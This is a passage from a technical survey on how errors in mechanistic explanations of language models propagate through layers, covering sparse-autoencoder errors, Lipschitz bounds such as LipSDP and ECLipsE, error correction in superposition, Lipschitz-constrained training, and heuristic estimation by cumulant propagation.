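In one test on GPT-2 small, replacing the activations at a single layer with their reconstruction raised the loss from about 3.3 to at most 3.6. A rise of 0.3 cuts the probability of the correct token by about a quarter in the geometric mean. Explaining the whole model means replacing the activations at all 12 layers at once. If 12 increases of 0.3 added up, the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 37. Single-layer tests can't show whether the increases would add up, cancel or compound.

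The available tests across several layers suggest that the combined errors are large. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined a circuit in Gemma-2 2B that matches a verb to its subject across a relative clause. Deleting the error terms from the circuit destroyed the model's performance on this task. Restoring a narrow group of features in the late-middle layers repaired it completely, so the damage passed through a small part of the network. One hypothesis is that the error terms contain intermediate versions of features that the model builds over several layers. If so, they are part of the computation, and treating them as noise would be a mistake.

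Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the feedforward layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of later feedforward layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, the model with the largest transcoder predicts the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. On the other half, the combined approximation errors were enough to change the most likely token, even though they were not chosen adversarially.

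### Does the growth of activations shrink early errors?

One proposed reason for damping is that activations get longer from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, or about eightfold over the whole model. Each block normalizes its input, so an error's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's. An error that starts at 10% of the activation's length and keeps its own length ends at about 1.2% of the activation's length.

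The growth of activations with depth plausibly explains why an error does little harm when later layers don't respond to it, but it barely improves the worst case. If each block can stretch an error by a factor of 1.5, 48 blocks can stretch it by up to 2.8 × 10⁸. The activations grow roughly eightfold over those blocks, so the relative error can still end up about 3.4 × 10⁷ times as large as at the start.

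Growth also can't be the main cause of plateaus. That explanation depends on normalization, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost the same plateaus in a version of GPT-2 without normalization layers. They caution that this version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so a model trained from scratch without normalization might behave differently.

### Error correction in superposition

The other proposed reason is that networks learn to remove errors. Language models probably represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly affects the readings of the others. With 100 active features of size 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an inactive feature is typically off by about √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Hänni and colleagues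 (2024) with the argument that a network can compute with features in superposition only if it keeps removing this interference.

Two ReLU neurons can do this for a feature that should be either 0 or 1:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2).

The function f maps readings up to 1/4 to 0 and readings of at least 3/4 to 1, with a slope of 2 in between. Applying f in three successive layers takes a reading of 0.4 to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, which removes the error. A random disturbance of length 1 in 4096 dimensions would change each reading by about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, which is small enough for f to remove. A disturbance of the same length along a feature's own direction would change that feature's reading from 0 to 1, and f would not correct it.

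The same function shows why error correction doesn't make a network's Lipschitz constant small. Readings of 0.49 and 0.51 move apart until one becomes 0 and the other 1, and after 32 layers the slope at 1/2 is 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion. Any function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 has an average slope of 1 between them, so if it is flat near both ends, it must be steeper than 1 somewhere in between. A network that removes errors near its usual activations while keeping different activations distinct has to amplify errors somewhere else.

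### Do the measurements fit error correction?

If later layers remove small errors in each feature separately, a disturbance along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than one of the same size split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network had changed by a set amount. Their candidate features included differences between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

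They summarized the results by an exponent p. If a disturbance has components c₁ and c₂ along two directions to which the model is equally sensitive, its effect in their formula depends on |c₁|ᵖ + |c₂|ᵖ. At p = 2, only the disturbance's length matters. At larger p, an even mixture of the two directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a disturbance along one direction to have the same effect.

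| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions optimized for a large effect | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The candidate features consistently scored above the controls, and the result for matched prompts held in all six models, but the difference is small. If the formula extends to more directions, then at p = 2.42 a disturbance divided evenly among 100 features would need to be only about 1.5 times as long as one along a single feature to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their candidates only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and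 it fell toward 2 as they tilted the directions away from those features.

They also give other explanations for plateaus, such as that a network may have learned to be robust near ordinary activations without correcting each feature separately. Searching for directions with a high p also found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Heimersheim had already become less confident in the earlier finding that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes toward other real activations than toward random ones, because the work with Lee showed that the choice of baseline might explain much of it.

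In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error correction in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted synthetic vectors that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. At many layers these vectors got shorter, while real activations usually get longer. After more layers, the synthetic vectors grew at nearly the same rate as real activations. The researchers interpret this as the vectors moving into regions that activations from natural text occupy.

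An activation that moves into a natural region may end up in the wrong one. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for refusals and another for compliant answers. Moving the activation at a single token position into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. If an error term carries an activation from one region into another, the damping that removes small errors would preserve the mistake.

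### Directions chosen to do harm

In the experiment on mixtures, the most sensitive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive ones. An optimizer can find sensitive directions without any information about what they mean, and this kind of search produced the directions in the table's third row. Researchers have also attacked language models by searching for a change to the activations that makes the model produce a chosen continuation.

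Random tests miss such directions because high-dimensional spaces have so many others. Suppose the later layers stretch one direction 100-fold and leave all the others in a 4,096-dimensional space unchanged. A random error of length 1 then typically grows to a length of about 1.9. The chance that a random error grows even 50-fold is less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰, so no feasible number of trials would reveal the worst direction. An explanation's error isn't random, so it could still lie along that direction.

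The measurements therefore suggest that, on ordinary text, a moderate error at a single layer usually changes a language model's output far less than a product of layer constants would allow. The evidence is weaker for errors at many layers at once, and it doesn't limit the effect of an error on untested inputs. Lee and Heimersheim's 2 million tokens came from 16,000 text sequences. Even if an error term had done no harm in any of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it harms fewer than about one in 5,000 similar sequences, which is far from ruling out a one-in-a-billion mechanism.

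## Can the bound be tightened or replaced, and at what cost?

Unlike measurements on ordinary text, the product bound covers untested inputs, but it is usually too large to use. Researchers have looked for smaller bounds by analyzing several layers together, restricting the claim to a region around one input, and training networks to have a small product of norms. Others estimate the likely effect of an error without guaranteeing a maximum.

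### Analyzing the layers together

Semidefinite methods get smaller bounds than the product bound by using the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. If the input to a ReLU changes by v and its output changes by a, then a lies between 0 and v, so a(v − a) is never negative. The methods multiply each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative multiplier and add the results. They search for multipliers for which the sum implies a bound on the change in the network's output.

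Consider the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). Let d be the change in x, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The two inequalities are a(3d − a) ≥ 0 and b(2d − b) ≥ 0. With multipliers 2 and 3, expanding the terms confirms that

9d² − (a − b)² = 2·a(3d − a) + 3·b(2d − b) + (3d − a − b)² + b².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most 3 times as much as x does. The product bound for this network is about 5.1.

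For a whole network, a choice of multipliers gives a valid limit if a certain matrix, with one row for every input, neuron and output, has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest limit is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. LipSDP, the 2019 method, solves this program for all the layers at once. Syed and Hu show that one choice of multipliers reproduces the product bound, so the smallest limit is never larger than that bound. But for 32 weight matrices and 1,000 neurons per layer, the matrix has 33,000 rows, and they describe scaling LipSDP to very large networks as an open question.

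ECLipsE splits the large problem into a small one for each layer. The product bound tracks only the length of the error from layer to layer, so it treats the possible errors as a ball. ECLipsE tracks an ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and short in others. In the chain that alternates diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2), now with ReLUs in between, the first layer turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid that reaches 2 along one axis and 1/2 along the other. The second layer turns it back into the ball. After 32 layers, ECLipsE therefore gives a bound of 1, which is exact, while the product bound is 4.3 billion.

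ECLipsE-Fast saves computation by using the same multiplier for all the neurons in a layer. It calculates this multiplier from a formula, so it needs no semidefinite solver, and the number of spectral norms it computes is proportional to the number of layers. On the alternating chain it gives a bound of about 230,000. This is far below the product bound, but the ECLipsE-Fast bound still grows by a factor of about 1.46 per layer, even though the network doesn't amplify anything.

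The formula also ignores the layers that come later, so a choice that looks best at one layer may not give the smallest final bound. Syed and Hu derive a family of alternatives, some of which replace the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along each row. Each gives a valid bound, so one can compute several and keep the smallest. Syed and Hu report that their bounds consistently improve on ECLipsE-Fast.

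### How much a tighter bound gained on a trained network

Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's function unchanged, so we can get part of the gain more easily by searching for the equivalent network with the smallest product bound. In the alternating chain, halving the weights into one neuron and doubling those into the other turns every layer into the identity, so the product falls to 1.

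Kuang and colleagues also timed the methods on their small digit classifier. They used a standard optimizer to search for the best scaling of the 200 hidden neurons.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the spectral norms | 26.78 | not given |
| Product after the best rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE took about five minutes, almost as long as training the network, and Kuang and colleagues expect LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling achieved more than half of the reduction in about a tenth of the time. They add that the remaining gap almost vanishes in other settings, such as training with an adaptive optimizer.

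With the ECLipsE bound, an input error to this network can be 1.5 times as long as with the product bound and still pass the test √2·Δ < margin. If the gain per layer stayed the same, it would reach about 75-fold over 32 layers, which would lower the limit for layers of norm 1.5 from 431,000 to about 5,800. The limit would still grow exponentially with depth. One small network is weak evidence for how the gain changes with depth.

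These methods assume a chain of matrices with nonlinearities that act on one neuron at a time and have slopes in a fixed range. Standard attention doesn't fit this description. Explanations are usually wrong at several layers, and each error would need its own bound for the layers after it.

### Bounds that use only the weights

Semidefinite methods ignore the biases, so Kuang and colleagues' argument about weight-only bounds applies to them too, and their bounds can also be exponentially loose in deep networks. For example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing one bias gives ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which has a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 1. A semidefinite method gives both functions the same bound, so that bound must be at least 3.

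Kuang and colleagues prove that the gap can grow with layer width for tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, as well as for ReLU. But they constructed the networks in their proofs to show this growth, so the proofs don't establish how much of the looseness in a trained network comes from the biases.

### Bounds that hold near one input

A local bound can use the biases. The usual approach first finds lower and upper limits on every neuron's input over some region, using intervals or the linear relaxations from verifiers. Only ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative then keep the full range of slopes from 0 to 1. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) with x between 0.5 and 1.5, both neurons are always active, so the slope is 3 − 2 = 1 and the bound is exact. Like interval bounds, local bounds can also detect neurons that never activate.

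If the local constant is L within distance r of an input, no disturbance shorter than both r and margin/(√2·L) can change the answer. With a margin of 5, L = 10 and r = 0.1, the second limit is about 0.35, so the certificate covers disturbances only up to 0.1. Covering larger disturbances requires a larger region, where more ReLUs could be either on or off and L is larger. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large.

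The activation plateaus in language models suggest that local Lipschitz constants around ordinary activations may be small. A proof would have to cover every direction, though, and the experiments tested only a limited number.

For a single prompt, we can measure the effect of an explanation's error without a bound by running the model with and without the explanation and comparing the answers. A local bound is useful when the claim covers a set of activations, such as those from many rewordings of a sentence, or when we want to allow the unexplained part to take any value up to a given size.

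Combining local certificates into one that covers all activations is not feasible in high dimensions. Covering an n-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2ⁿ of them, or about 10²³¹ for activations with 768 entries. A mechanism that acts on one input in a billion could easily lie outside every region checked.

### Training a network to have a small product

Kuang and colleagues argue that training can make the product bound tight. Many sets of weights compute nearly the same function, so an optimizer can often lower the product while hardly changing the function. Their method adds the product to the training loss as a penalty and strengthens the penalty whenever the product exceeds a chosen target.

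They also replace ReLU. Each of their neurons outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. As the input changes, this pair of numbers moves along a circle, and a tiny change in the input moves it by exactly the same distance. No neuron can be inactive. The biases also become part of the weights, because

w·sin(x + b) = (w·sin b)·cos x + (w·cos b)·sin x.

When two neurons cancel, as sin(x) and sin(x + π) do, their combined weights are zero, and the spectral norm of the weight matrix reflects this.

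Kuang and colleagues tested how well a network could fit handwritten digits while keeping its Lipschitz bound below a target. They used ten targets between 10 and 100 and compared their method with four architectures that meet the target by construction. The table shows training loss (lower is better) and includes two of the four, Sandwich and CPL.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
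|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine and sine network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL did at the three tightest. The claim that a simple product can outperform semidefinite methods is therefore true here, with qualifications. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the differences in loss had little effect on accuracy. With ordinary ReLUs, penalizing the product beat Sandwich only at the three loosest targets, so much of the advantage comes from the new nonlinearity. All the networks had two hidden layers of width 100, which is too shallow to test exponential growth.

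The cosine and sine network had a clearer advantage in a second experiment. Each network had to compress images of digits to between 8 and 128 numbers and then reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a measure of distance that the network also learned. The cosine and sine network's training error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best method that uses only linear maps. The other constrained networks did about as well as principal component analysis or worse.

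### What small bounds cost in larger models

Newhouse and colleagues found a case in which a much smaller bound did not reduce accuracy. They trained two small classifiers to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with capped weight norms and a bound of 15.2, and one without caps and a bound of 7,618.8. Under adversarial attack, the capped network's accuracy fell more slowly as the allowed perturbation grew. However, 45% is low for CIFAR-10.

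The tradeoff was much worse for transformers trained on internet text. The cap applies to the norm of each weight matrix. All the capped models in the table use the modified residual connections and attention described earlier.

| Cap on each norm | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
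| No cap, ordinary model | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The model with a bound of 10 gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 155, compared with 1 in 27 for the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model took four times as many training tokens and an enormous bound. The modified architecture needs some cap, because its training diverged without one. An earlier design called LipsFormer, which doesn't constrain the weights during training, reached only 30.1% with a bound of 10¹³⁰.

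Even with the bound of 10, the unexplained part must be very small for the test to pass. Depth contributes very little to the bound, since the model multiplies its final scores by 8. But Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by the root mean square of a vector's entries, not by its length. If the model has 50,000 scores, an input error with a root mean square of ε can move the list of scores by a length of up to 10·ε·√50,000 ≈ 2,240·ε. For an answer with a margin of 5, the test passes only if ε is below about 0.0016. No activation in the model exceeds a root mean square of 1, so the explanation would have to be accurate to about 0.2%.

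Constrained training also changes the model, so a researcher who uses it to explain an existing model gets a guarantee about a different one. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a different architecture, or an approach that goes beyond a global Lipschitz bound, could help limit the bound's growth with depth.

### Estimating the error instead of bounding it

Suppose n errors, each of size ε, add up in one output. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is nε. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about √n·ε. The square of the sum e₁ + … + eₙ contains n terms eᵢ², each equal to ε², and n(n − 1) terms eᵢeⱼ with i ≠ j. The eᵢeⱼ terms average to 0 because the errors are independent with mean zero, so the expected square is nε², and its square root is √n·ε. For 10,000 errors, the worst case is 10,000ε and the typical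 total is about 100ε.

Setting the average of eᵢeⱼ to zero is an instance of a more general assumption called the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes that when we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we should estimate the average of XY as the product of the two averages. We can revise this estimate if we notice a relation between X and Y.

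The main example comes from number theory. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate is convincing. The same argument implies that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

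A program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues would like a "heuristic estimator", a program that accepts any set of arguments and always returns a best guess, which further arguments can revise. It should satisfy several conditions, such as respecting proofs and giving the same answer when someone repeats an argument. They knew of no estimator that meets all these conditions.

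When Gross and colleagues replaced their leftover matrices with random numbers, their estimate of this kind for the attention error was much closer to the true value than any of their worst-case bounds. In the example with 32 layers and an error of 0.01 at each layer, if the errors are independent and later layers neither amplify nor shrink a typical error, the typical total would be 0.01 × √32 ≈ 0.057. This is well within a margin of 5, while the layerwise bound for layers with a constant of 1.5 is 8,600.

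### Carrying averages through a network

To estimate a network's output, we can carry a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, much as interval propagation carries limits. The simplest version tracks only each neuron's average and treats the neurons as independent. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail, using a small logical circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates does. Each gate equals 1 for three-eighths of all inputs, so assuming independence gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 25%, because the gates share an input and therefore usually agree.

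Tracking the covariances between neurons would correct this kind of mistake. Cumulant propagation also tracks relations among three or more neurons. Means are cumulants of order 1, covariances are cumulants of order 2, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. The method treats any cumulant it doesn't track as zero.

Treating the missing cumulants as zero can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If we don't track the covariance of X and Z and set it to 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't be negative. A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues know how to make this kind of repair in simple cases, but not for higher orders in general.

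*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used the method to estimate the average output of fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, over random Gaussian inputs. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, they needed 10 to 100 times fewer. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4.

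Depth therefore matters, but probably less than it does for the product bound. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where K is the highest order that the method tracks. At K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 8, whereas it squares a product bound. Each extra order multiplies the running time by about n. In the current implementation, most of the actual running time also goes to small operations that add little to the operation count.

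Wu and colleagues' result on rare events is most relevant to mechanisms that act on very few inputs. Random sampling with N samples is worse than guessing zero for an event with a probability below 1/N. They estimated how often one output of a random network exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695. The method did better than all the alternatives they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

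### Errors that are related or chosen

Estimates based on independence are very sensitive to small correlations. For example, if 10,000 errors of size 1 are independent with mean 0, the chance that their sum exceeds 1,000 in size is less than 1 in 10²¹. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.01, the typical size of the sum is about 1,000. The sum is also about 1,000 if the errors are independent but have mean 0.1.

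The error terms of an explanation could easily be related in this way. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so when an explanation misses a mechanism the network has learned, the missing terms add up on certain inputs. Evidence from sparse autoencoders supports this concern, since their errors are partly predictable and can carry features that a task needs. An estimate that treats the errors as noise would then be most wrong when they contain the mechanism the researcher is looking for.

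Christiano and colleagues state that the probabilities from such arguments cover only chance, not the possibility that someone later finds a relation that changes the estimate completely. Mathematicians have long looked for such relations among the primes without finding one that overturns the standard estimates. Nobody has spent nearly as long studying the part of a network that a new explanation leaves unexplained.

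Arguments can also mislead when someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the correct argument has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that a person who searches for misleading arguments will usually succeed, however good the estimator is. They discuss this as a general limit on heuristic reasoning, but it would matter in practice if a developer who wants to release a model also supplied the arguments for its safety.

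Wu and colleagues leave trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They did train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights and the weights stop being random during training. They propose splitting a network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that can be treated as independent. They think that identifying the structured part will probably require a record of the training, or of how an adversary chose the weights. Developers could keep such a record for their own models, but an adversary would have no reason to provide one.
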